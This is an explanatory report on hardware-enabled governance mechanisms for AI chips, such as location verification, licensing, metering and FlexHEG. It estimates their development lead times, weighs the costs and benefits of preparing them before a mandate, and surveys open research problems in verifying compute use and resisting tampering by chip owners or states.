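# How Far to Take AI Chip Governance Before It Is Required

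## What chip governance features are and why some want them ready early

A chip governance feature is a function, in an AI chip or the equipment around it, that checks, reports or limits where the chip is or what its owner does with it. Researchers usually call these functions hardware-enabled mechanisms, or HEMs. Many other products already contain something similar. A security module in the iPhone stops unauthorised applications from being installed, and Google uses a comparable mechanism to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes both examples. The same techniques could let a government check that an exported AI chip has not reached a forbidden country, or let one state verify how much computing power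 another used to train an AI model. Governments may one day require these features by law, and researchers, companies and officials disagree about how much of the engineering to finish beforehand.

### Why rules might attach to AI chips

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for the vast numbers of simple multiplications and additions needed to train an AI model and to run it afterwards (inference). Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres.

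Few companies make AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. The Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argues that because a small number of allied countries hold the supply chain for the most advanced chips, only those countries would need to coordinate to put a governance mechanism into all of them. This argument is weaker for Huawei, because an agreement among US allies would not bind a Chinese designer. Huawei has also drawn on TSMC's factories, however, and CSIS repeats the allegation that it obtained more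 than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

Chips are also easier to count than the other inputs to AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators turn to computing power before data or algorithms. Training runs need physical infrastructure that draws a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Export controls and licences can stop buyers from getting advanced chips. The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is a rough measure of its capability.

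The installed base is all the chips, of every generation, in use at a given moment. To add up chips of different strengths, Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation.

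Chips are much harder to count after export. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but CNAS points out that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department can reliably learn who holds a chip once it has been exported. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

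AI chips also stay in service for years, though people in the industry dispute how many. SpaceDaily reported that Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six years, while critics such as the investor Michael Burry think two or three is realistic. The dispute is mostly about accounting, but it matters for regulation because a feature that comes only with new chips will be missing from old ones for as long as they stay in use. Old chips can remain useful for longer than their age suggests. Newer software makes Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first, according to Alpine Macro analysts cited by Fortune (2025). But sales have grown so quickly that Epoch AI estimates the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's AI computing power even if no chip ever wore out. If sales kept growing at that pace, a rule that reached every new chip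 would cover most of the world's capacity well before the last old chip went out of service.

Export control is the most immediate use for these features, and governments are considering others. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, but Ansari finds that developers report these figures themselves and that no jurisdiction he examined has an independent technical way to check them. A treaty would increase the need for such checks, because each side would want proof that the other was keeping to a limit without opening its own laboratories to inspectors.

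### Four mechanisms that recur

Location verification would check that a chip is in the country or area where it is supposed to be. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A quick reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning would not work because its signals are too weak to pass through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

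Offline licensing would let a chip run at full speed only while it holds a valid signed licence. The licence might last for a set time or amount of computation, and the chip would slow down or stop when it ran out. CNAS stresses that this need not give anyone the power to switch off a chip at will. The issuer could decline to renew a licence, and the scheme could require several governments and companies to jointly sign each one.

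Metering would record how much work a chip does by tracking operations performed, time elapsed, power drawn, and data moved to and from memory. With trustworthy meters, a company could show that a training run stayed under a legal threshold without revealing its code or data. The H100 already contains counters for many of these quantities, but Ansari considers them weak protection against someone determined to cheat, because Nvidia built them for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them.

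The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a design that could do all three jobs and others that nobody has specified yet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a second processor, the guarantee processor, that sits inside a sealed, tamper-proof enclosure, between the AI chip and the outside world. It could check claims about what the chip is doing or enforce rules, and whoever had the authority could change those rules later.

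### The parts they share

All four mechanisms depend on a root of trust, a small protected part of a chip that holds secret keys and checks the chip's startup software. When the chip powers on, the root of trust blocks any startup software that lacks the manufacturer's signature. A well-designed one also blocks older versions with known flaws. According to CNAS's working paper, Nvidia's latest data-centre GPUs already have both protections, though probably not in a form that would withstand an attacker with physical access to the chip.

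The secret keys make attestation possible. Attestation is a signed statement by a chip that remotely proves its identity and the state of its software. Typically, the checker first sends the chip a random number. The root of trust signs that number together with a digital fingerprint of the software now running, and the checker compares the signature with the manufacturer's records. The random number prevents anyone from recording an old, valid statement and passing it off as new. Location verification is essentially attestation in which the checker also times the reply to limit how far away the chip could be. Without the chip's signature, any ordinary computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. An attacker who extracts the key can also do this, because the key produces valid signatures on any machine. Much of the argument about these mechanisms is therefore about physical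 security.

A designer can put the rest of a mechanism either into firmware or into the silicon itself. Firmware is low-level software stored on a device. Manufacturers can usually update it after sale, so they can add a firmware mechanism to chips that customers already own. Circuits etched into silicon are fixed for the life of the chip. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a firmware licence check that uses the chip's existing security hardware is the fastest kind to deploy, but a sophisticated physical attack on a single point could defeat it. The paper instead proposes building future chips with thousands of small security blocks that each check for authorisation separately. Owners may also decline to install a firmware update, so Petrie and colleagues would have the guarantee processor block any chip that had gone too long without one, for example three months.

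A mechanism built into silicon has to follow the same path as every new chip. Engineers first describe the chip's logic in code, simulate it for errors and turn it into a physical layout. The finished design then goes to the factory, a step called tape-out, after which changes are slow and costly. The factory makes a set of masks, which work somewhat like stencils, and uses them to print the circuits layer by layer onto silicon wafers over several months. Engineers test the first samples, and a serious fault in the circuits can require new masks and a second tape-out. The chips then go into volume production, are packaged with memory, assembled into servers and installed in a data centre.

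A new circuit has to be added before tape-out, when the chip's design is sent for manufacturing, or it must wait for the next chip. An enclosure can be added later, when the finished chip is assembled, and firmware can be added later still. An attacker could also exploit each of these steps. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines the threats from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single countermeasure is sufficient, so several would have to be layered.

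### Five places to stop

Work on any of these mechanisms can stop at one of five points to wait for a mandate, meaning a law or binding rule that requires chipmakers or chip owners to have the mechanism. The points differ in what exists when work stops.

- Research leaves a paper: a description of the mechanism, an analysis of how someone might defeat it and perhaps an estimate of its cost. Nobody has built anything.
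- A prototype is a device or program that works in a laboratory, usually on a few chips and under conditions its builders chose.
- A standard is a written specification that several parties accept, so that chips from different companies respond to the same check in the same way. Existing examples in neighbouring fields include FIPS 140-3, a US government standard that defines four levels of security for processors that handle secrets, and Caliptra, an open specification for hardware-level protection in chips.
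- A manufacture-ready design is one that a factory could start making. A chipmaker has fitted the mechanism into the layout of a real product and tested it there, but has not put it into production.
- A fielded feature is in chips that customers own. It may be switched on, or it may lie idle until a rule calls for it.

The order can vary. A location check that runs only in software does not need to be manufactured, so it can go straight from prototype to customers. Companies also often ship a feature first and agree on a standard afterwards.

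The nearest published equivalent is Ansari's scale, which sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness: speculative, requiring research and development, near-term and currently deployable. On-chip metering is at the second level. The scale measures technical maturity, which is only part of what matters to a government that wants to act quickly. Its top level includes both functional prototypes and production systems, but that government would have much more work to do if a feature existed only in a laboratory prototype than if it were already in a million shipped chips. The scale also doesn't account for the need for companies to agree, which can delay a mechanism that already works.

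### The case for early work and the case against

The cost of preparing chip governance features before a mandate exists depends heavily on the mechanism. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only location check would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. However, *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial" and argues that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention. New silicon and sealed enclosures would cost far more than location verification.

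A feature that reports on a chip or limits it can drive away customers, and whoever gains control of it can abuse it. These may be bigger objections than cost. Both CNAS and its critics can point to the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device that officials presented as a security improvement but that contained a back door through which the government could read private data. Nvidia has campaigned with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, quotes the slogan in *The Chip Security Act* and replies that the checks it supports involve none of these. An unused feature in shipped chips raises more worry than a paper about one, because the chips' owners have to trust that nobody will switch it on without good reason.

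Waiting for a mandate before starting development would delay the features. In January 2024, CNAS expected that developing and deploying on-chip mechanisms would take months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one. It recommended starting at once because an installed feature need not be used until there is a reason. The later CNAS paper adds that rushed mechanisms could force a bad choice between security and usability. Ansari argues that such rules are practical because manufacturing is concentrated, and that this concentration may last only about as long as development would take. These arguments are strongest if a mandate is likely and early work would shorten the wait. If no mandate comes, the money will have been spent and suspicion about the features will remain.

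In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to passing a first mandate, the Chip Security Act, which covers only location. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass.

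## Measuring what each stage of preparation saves

Preparing a chip governance feature early is useful only if it shortens the lead time, which is the time from a government's decision to require the feature until it covers enough chips to matter. The value of stopping at a paper, a prototype or a finished design depends on how much lead time reaching that stage saves and how much the time saved is worth.

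### Lead time as a sum of steps

If nobody has prepared anything, six steps lie between the decision and useful coverage:

lead time = research + prototype and attack testing + standard + chip design + production + replacement of the installed base − overlap

The last term is the time engineers save by working on several steps at once. It matters because finishing a step in advance helps only if other work would have had to wait for it. Suppose a standards committee needs one year, a prototype team needs two, and both would start on the day of the decision. Finishing the standard beforehand would save no time, because the prototype would still take two years.

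The early steps overlap the most. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a roadmap of four projects for building a FlexHEG: an enclosure that shows whether anyone has opened it, the guarantee processor itself, a reliable log of the calculations the chip performs, and software that checks the log against rules. Each later project depends on the one before it. The processor needs the enclosure's protection, the log is only as trustworthy as the processor that keeps it, and the checking software needs a log to read.

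Most of the work can still run in parallel, because engineers can use stand-ins. One team could develop the log on a reprogrammable network card attached to an ordinary AI chip and secure the log later. Another could write the checks using the calculation records that common AI software such as PyTorch already produces. Only the final integration has to wait for all four projects. The roadmap's estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, and a larger team could finish much of that work sooner.

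The later steps, from chip design through production to the replacement of older chips, mostly have to happen in sequence. Attack testing can run alongside design, but if testers find a flaw in the circuits after tape-out, the fix may have to wait for the next chip. Nvidia appears to introduce a new data-centre architecture every one to two years, according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecaster's blog post, so a mechanism that misses one tape-out by a month could reach customers a year or more late. Preparation therefore saves time in jumps, and the last month of work on a design may save a year even if the earlier months saved nothing.

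A missing standard can delay the decision as well as the engineering. Petrie and colleagues would like export controls and government purchasing rules to require tamper protection, but they note that no standard exists for tamper protection suited to AI chips. A government writing such a rule would therefore have no standard to cite.

### The published estimates

The most cited estimate is from CNAS, which said in January 2024 that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years of technical effort. Most of that time is for securing chips against physical tampering, since CNAS thought moderate effort would close the other gaps. Ansari reports that the estimate also includes a further 4 years for sufficiently widespread deployment, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

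Petrie and Aarne estimate that a mechanism built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to deploy. They allow 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chip designs, which they call a rough estimate because Nvidia does not publish its engineering timelines. Some of their sources say that a major change of architecture takes three years from design to rollout. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to replace old ones in frontier AI development, based on Epoch AI's data on past generations of Nvidia chips. They count from when the chipmaker begins active work, so the total leaves out earlier research and any time spent persuading the chipmaker to take part. If integration turns out to be straightforward, they estimate 2 to 4 years for deployment through a firmware update or parts added to existing chips.

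*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the shortest estimates. It expects that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take 1 to 3 years, and that new chips with stronger security would take 2 to 5 years, including the time to saturate the installed base. It gives 1 to 3 years for operating licences enforced by firmware and 2 to 4 years for location checks that time a chip's replies. All of these figures assume political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic", describe the estimates as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them.

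Their lower figure for new chips, two years for the whole process, is hard to reconcile with the 2.7 years that Petrie and Aarne allow for replacement alone. Political will could speed up the engineering, but governments would probably have to make owners scrap or switch off working chips to replace the stock that fast.

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives the longest estimate, 6 to 12 years from early 2026. Its author reads a table in the CNAS report as allowing 4 to 8 years to develop fully tamper-proof chips, subtracts about a year for progress since 2024, and adds 3 to 5 years to replace the chips in major data centres. The author would add another year if chip companies waited for a draft policy before starting in earnest. The estimate is much longer than CNAS's headline figure, probably because it is for ideal protection against the strongest attackers.

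| Estimate | Mechanism | Development | Replacing older chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, with deployment as reported by Ansari | Secure mechanisms in new chips | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG in new chips | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG by firmware or added parts | Not separated | Not needed | 2–4 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | New chips with stronger security | Not separated | Included | 2–5 years |
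| Scher and Thiergart | Processor and enclosure added to existing chips or servers | Not separated | Not needed | 1–3 years |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Fully tamper-proof new chips | 3–7 years | 3–5 years | 6–12 years |

These estimates are all expert judgements, because nobody has yet taken a mechanism of this kind through every step. Their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the FlexHEG paper, Scher and Thiergart cite the CNAS report for many of their mechanisms, and the blog post starts from CNAS's table.

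The estimates also depend on how strong an attack the mechanism has to withstand. CNAS proposes a staged rollout that starts with firmware updates, moves on to chips that show evidence of tampering and ends with chips that resist it. According to the blog post, the firmware stage would take months but provide weak security. A government that accepted weak protection at first could need much less lead time than the table shows.

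### How much of the wait development removes

On the CNAS figures, finishing all development beforehand would save 1.5 of 5.5 years in the short case (27 percent) and 4 of 8 years in the long case (50 percent), leaving four years in both. Petrie and Aarne's figures give almost the same shares if their low estimates for development and replacement are paired, and likewise their high ones. The share falls to 20 percent if development is quick and replacement is slow, and rises to 60 percent if development is slow and replacement is quick. Preparation saves more for mechanisms that are harder to develop. For tamper-proof chips, the blog post's figures give a share of 50 to 58 percent.

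How long replacement takes depends mainly on how fast the total stock grows. Suppose every chip sold after a certain date has the feature, no older chip is retired, and total computing power doubles every d months. After t months the older chips make up 2^(−t/d) of the total, so the feature covers 1 − 2^(−t/d). Computing power from Nvidia chips was doubling every 10 months, according to the Epoch AI analysis that Petrie and Aarne use. At that pace the feature would cover half of the total after 10 months, 90 percent after 33 months and 96 percent after 47 months. The 33 and 47 months are close to the ends of Petrie and Aarne's range of 2.7 to 3.9 years.

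If the doubling time stretched to 20 months, reaching 90 percent would take five and a half years. Petrie and Aarne warn that growth may slow after 2030, because AI chips would by then use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. A slowdown would lengthen the part of the wait that remains even when development is already finished.

How much coverage is enough depends on the rule. A location requirement for exports starts to work with the first chip that ships under it, although it doesn't cover chips already abroad. A treaty that limits the size of training runs is harder to satisfy. Coverage reaches 90 percent in the calculation above because the total has grown tenfold, but the old chips are all still there, and a country that kept them outside the scheme could do more with them each year as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed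 for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later.

No published estimate divides the development time among the separate steps. To compare them, this section assumes an illustrative split of the four years of development in CNAS's long case: six months of research, a year of prototyping and attack testing, six months to agree on a standard, 18 months of chip design and six months of production, with no overlap. Replacement adds another four years.

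| Where preparation stops | Lead time removed | Lead time left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing prepared | 0 years | 8 years |
| Research | 0.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Prototype | 1.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Standard | 2 years | 6 years |
| Manufacture-ready design | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Fielded feature, in all new chips for two years | 6 years | 2 years |
| Fielded feature, in all new chips for four years | 8 years | 0 years |

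A different split would change the middle rows but not the four years of replacement, which begin only once chips with the feature are shipping. Adding the feature instead to chips that customers already own could avoid most of that period, which is why the estimates for firmware and added parts are so much shorter.

### What a saved year is worth

Preparation resembles an option in finance. The buyer pays a fixed sum now for the ability to act later, and loses the sum if the occasion never comes. A simple formula puts a value on it:

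value of preparing = (chance of a mandate × years saved × value of one year) − (cost of preparing now + upkeep)

The value of saving a year is the benefit of having the rule work a year sooner, compared with whatever the government would do in the meantime. Cruder methods are available. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately, with inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. A year without a finished chip mechanism may do little harm if the other side lets the inspectors in, but could do a lot of harm if it refuses.

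As an example, developing a FlexHEG as far as a working prototype and then keeping the team and the design up to date for five years might cost $75 million. This assumes $50 million for the prototype, which is within Petrie and Aarne's range of $10 million to $100 million for a major outside effort, and $5 million a year for the upkeep. The illustrative split above gives a saving of 1.5 years. For the chance of a mandate, I use the 15 percent that *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives for the United States and China signing an AI treaty that involves such hardware by 2030. Its author says the forecasts rest largely on intuition. The value of a year, $500 million, is purely an assumption.

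The expected benefit is then 0.15 × 1.5 × $500 million, or $112.5 million. Subtracting the $75 million leaves a gain of $37.5 million. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption | Unfavourable value | Result | Favourable value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mandate | 5% | −$37.5 million | 50% | +$300 million |
| Years saved | 0.5 | −$37.5 million | 3 | +$150 million |
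| Value of one year | $50 million | −$64 million | $5 billion | +$1.05 billion |
| Cost of preparing now | $100 million | −$12.5 million | $10 million | +$77.5 million |

Changing any of the four assumptions can turn the gain into a loss, but the value of a year affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. With the other three fixed, the prototype pays for itself if a year is worth more than about $333 million. That figure will seem trivial to people who think an AI treaty could prevent a catastrophe, but it may seem far too high to people who expect inspections to work nearly as well.

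Most of this dispute doesn't matter for a cheap mechanism. The same blog post, written when the Chip Security Act was still at an early stage, put the chance of a US location requirement for exported chips before 2028 at about 50 percent. IAPS estimates that a software-only check would cost less than $1 million to prepare. At that chance and cost, preparation that saved only six months would break even if having the check were worth $4 million a year.

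The formula also somewhat overstates the cost. If a mandate comes, somebody will have to pay for the development anyway, so preparing early only means paying sooner. The money is wasted only if no mandate comes. At a 15 percent chance of a mandate, this makes little difference, since the expected waste is still $42.5 million of the $50 million. At 90 percent, the expected waste is $5 million, and the remaining objections to early work are mostly about trust and abuse.

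### Where the formula breaks down

The formula treats the chance of a mandate as fixed, but preparation can change it. Petrie and colleagues describe how companies might first adopt secure hardware to protect their own models, and how governments might then require it for certain data centres once a working design exists. Scher and Thiergart expect that good verification could help bring about international agreements, and cite a study of the INF Treaty, the 1987 US-Soviet missile agreement, as a precedent. The forecaster who gives a 15 percent chance of a treaty involving such hardware raises the chance of a treaty to about 30 percent if tamper-evident chips are available by 2029. Some of that increase probably doesn't come from the engineering, because a world that had built such chips would already be taking the problem more seriously.

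If preparation did double the chance to 30 percent, the benefit in the example would double to $225 million. But the formula would need another term, the change in the chance multiplied by the value of the mandate. For someone who thinks the mandate would do $1 billion of harm, the extra 15 percentage points cost $150 million, which is more than the increase in benefit. Opponents of a mandate may therefore reasonably object even to a cheap prototype that nobody has to use. Preparation could also lower the chance, if a feature looked enough like a backdoor to turn customers and legislators against a mandate.

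Prepared work also becomes outdated. Chip designs change every year or two, and Petrie and colleagues expect that keeping verification methods up to date could be slow and expensive. Suppose that, despite the upkeep, the time saved halves every three years. After five years, the 1.5 years in the example would shrink to less than six months, and the expected benefit to about $35 million, less than half the cost. A finished layout for one particular chip becomes outdated sooner than circuit designs, code and algorithms developed for a network card, which Petrie and Aarne think could later be adapted for a guarantee processor elsewhere on the hardware.

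Preparation may also save less if highly capable AI systems speed up the technical development, as the blog post suggests they might. They would probably help most with the log and the checking software, and much less with the factory or with replacing old chips. If so, the software would be the safest part of a FlexHEG to postpone.

The most serious weakness is the assumption that chipmakers would use what others had prepared. Most of the work on enclosures so far has come from outside the chip companies, and the forecaster warns that a company integrating a mechanism into its own chips might start development from scratch. The prototype would then save almost no time, whatever it had shown. Petrie and Aarne accept that any deployment in major data centres would need substantial cooperation from chip designers or data-centre operators, and they think help from the designers could speed up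 the research dramatically. In the worked example, a chipmaker's promise to use the prototype would be worth more than an 80% cut in its price.

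## Stopping at research: the questions still unanswered

Under the illustrative split above, stopping at research saves only half a year out of eight. But research can show whether a mechanism would work, and against whom, before anyone pays to build it. The answer is fairly clear for mechanisms that rely on cooperative owners. For mechanisms that would have to withstand a hostile government, several hard questions remain, and papers alone cannot answer all of them.

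### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari sorts his 20 mechanisms by purpose. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce limits on it. He rates each on a four-level scale adapted from technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in use).

| Level | TRL | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Functional prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
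| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Software location checks, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but no working prototype exists | On-chip metering, FlexHEG, off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear path to implementation | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

Some mechanisms appear on more than one level because their rating depends on the attacker. Remote attestation is near-term if it builds on the security features of today's commercial chips, but it requires R&D if it has to withstand a state with physical access to the chip. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95 percent accuracy on ten types of model. Ansari counts it as deployable where customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise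 their work. None of the eight entries on the top level of his summary adds a new function to a chip.

Ansari based the ratings on literature published between 2022 and 2026. He merged overlapping proposals, rated each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented state and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings are his own judgement, not checked by an expert panel, and he notes that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have developed some mechanisms further in secret.

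Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Domestic regulators can do much of their work with records that cloud companies already keep. His core list for a treaty among many states has six mechanisms, and four are at the R&D level: on-chip metering, FlexHEG, off-switches and proof of training. In proof of training, a developer saves snapshots of a model as it learns, so that a checker can rerun part of the process and compare the results.

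The other two mechanisms on the list, physical inspection and controls on chipmaking equipment, are much further along, so a treaty could start with inspectors and add chip mechanisms later. The mismatch also partly reflects how demanding a treaty is, since the checker cannot assume that the chip's owner, or even its maker, is honest.

### Checking a chip against its design

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the US research institute RAND, goes further into the open problems. Drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, it considers how states could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips when a government might direct its chip designers, factories, cloud companies and users to cheat together. Most of the problems had received little or no work as of early 2025, because security researchers usually assume they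 can trust at least one of these parties. Baker, Kulp and colleagues sketch a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical checks until research on the open problems makes substantial progress.

One unanswered question is how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. A hostile factory could add a hidden circuit or leave out part of the mechanism. It could also include the published root of trust as a decoy, without connecting it to the rest of the chip.

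Companies already take chips apart to investigate failures and fight patent disputes. Engineers strip the chip one layer at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit from the images. This destroys the chip, so inspectors would examine a random sample. The work is slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across. To speed this up, Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies of the chip at once, each to a different layer, or scanning only the part that handles security.

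Comparing the scan with the chip's published code is harder. An inspector could rerun the software that turned the code into a physical layout, but it may produce a slightly different layout each time, and running it for a single design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. One solution would be a tool that checks whether the scan and the code describe the same circuit, with nothing added. Even a perfect match would not rule out a backdoor in the code, so experts would have to search the code too.

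### Working out what a cluster ran

A treaty might forbid training certain models without first testing them. To enforce this, a checker would need to know what a cluster of chips had computed. The chips could report this if they ran only approved system software. In the protocol that Baker and colleagues sketch, the owner declares whether a job is training or inference and where in memory the model and data will be. The software checks this declaration against what the chips do and signs a certificate. It also counts the certificates, so that the owner cannot discard one unnoticed.

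The difficulty is that an owner could disguise a forbidden model as ordinary data, or connect an unmonitored chip that feeds instructions to the others. Allowing chips to work only with those that have a valid certificate would block the unmonitored chip. Recognising a disguised model is an open problem, although there are useful clues. For example, chips training a model repeatedly combine numbers with one another to update it, which moves the model's data around in a characteristic way. A solution would be a set of checks that stays accurate even when someone has written the code to mislead it.

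Network taps would avoid relying on the AI chip. A tap is a separate device that records the data passing between chips or servers, including the small programs, called kernels, that a GPU runs. A checker could rerun a sample of kernels on trusted hardware to confirm what they do. The checker could then either predict the traffic that the declared code should have produced or reconstruct the code from the traffic. Baker and colleagues call this analysis an unsolved problem.

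A single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so taps would have to record samples or process the data as it arrived. A tap between servers would be easier to build than one between individual chips, where the fastest connections are proprietary or packaged with the chip, but it would capture less. Encrypted traffic would also be unreadable unless the owner shared the keys.

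Research has made more progress on checking training records by rerunning parts of them. Someone could cheat by joining pieces of two training runs and presenting them as one. If the record has 1,000 segments and one false join, an inspector who reruns 20 random segments has only a 2 percent chance of finding it. Checking every segment for sudden jumps in the model's weights would work better and take little compute. Requiring a random order for the training data defeats any fake that depends on a carefully arranged sequence. These defences have had only limited experimental testing, and the random order does not work when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

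### Estimating computation from power readings

A power meter does not depend on the honesty of the chip either. An inspector could use one to estimate how much computation a data centre performed and then check that the declared jobs account for nearly all of it. In principle the estimate is simple:

operations performed = power drawn × operations per unit of energy, added up over time

The second factor is the problem because it depends on the type of arithmetic, how much data the chip moves, the temperature, the clock speed and the wear on the hardware. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. The share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent.

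Baker and colleagues therefore also consider counting the hours that chips were active and asking how many hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose a cluster runs for a million chip-hours and the inspector assumes no owner can use more than 40 percent of peak speed. An owner who secretly reaches 50 percent can finish the declared work in 800,000 chip-hours and use the other 200,000 for something else. If the inspector assumes 50 percent instead and an honest owner reaches only 40 percent, 200,000 legitimate chip-hours will look suspicious. Technical help from the inspector could bring the honest owner closer to the assumed figure.

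One power reading can also fit several kinds of work. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server's reading fits either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. An owner who ran 200 of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second could declare 100 of A and 100 of B, hiding half the work. The inspector could catch this by rejecting any declaration in which swapping the jobs between the servers would have produced more operations.

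A solution would be a model that predicts each chip's power use for each kind of work, with known margins of error, and evidence that one job cannot imitate another's power pattern. The remaining error may be acceptable early in a treaty, when hiding a small fraction of the world's computing power would matter little. It becomes less acceptable as the total grows and training a dangerous model takes less computing power.

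### Keeping keys safe in an owner's hands

A chip's owner can spend months trying to extract the secret keys that its governance mechanisms depend on. Kulp and colleagues examined this problem in a 2024 RAND working paper. Ansari reports their finding that the security features on Nvidia's H100 were designed for cloud customers who share machines, and "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Kulp and colleagues concluded that more research was needed before such mechanisms could stay secure in an adversary's hands.

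*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) is the report of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It covers how feasible each mechanism is, how it could be attacked and which research questions remain open. The mechanisms include private but verifiable reports of how much computing a job used. Kulp also co-wrote the 2025 RAND paper, so the warnings in the two RAND papers are not fully independent.

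The history of similar devices supports the warnings. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware for protecting keys and confidential data. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every hardware security module they had got hold of. But some products have improved. Publicly known methods for bypassing the iPhone's startup checks now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years.

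The danger depends on who is attacking. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker:

- Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly look for software flaws, and current techniques could in principle stop them.
- Well-funded groups could use commercially available tools to measure a chip's power use while it signs a message and work out the key. They could also disturb its voltage at the right moment to make a licence check fail.
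- States have laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive. They could do more damage by planting a backdoor at the design stage or in the factory, because it would then appear in every copy.

If physical attacks on single chips don't scale, protection doesn't need to be perfect. It may be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs of interference. CNAS also thinks tamper-evident chips could be secure enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. A sealed enclosure could provide that evidence, but only if the owner couldn't reseal it convincingly.

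A full solution would also have to guard against the chip's designer. The designer normally creates the keys and signs the firmware updates, so a hostile one could sign firmware that sends false reports. Baker and colleagues would like a dedicated security module with an open design that outside experts have examined closely. The treaty partners would also need a way to generate keys that the designer cannot copy and to cancel any that leak. Cancelling keys is routine in cryptography, but generating them on hardware that neither side fully trusts is much harder.

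### What could settle each question

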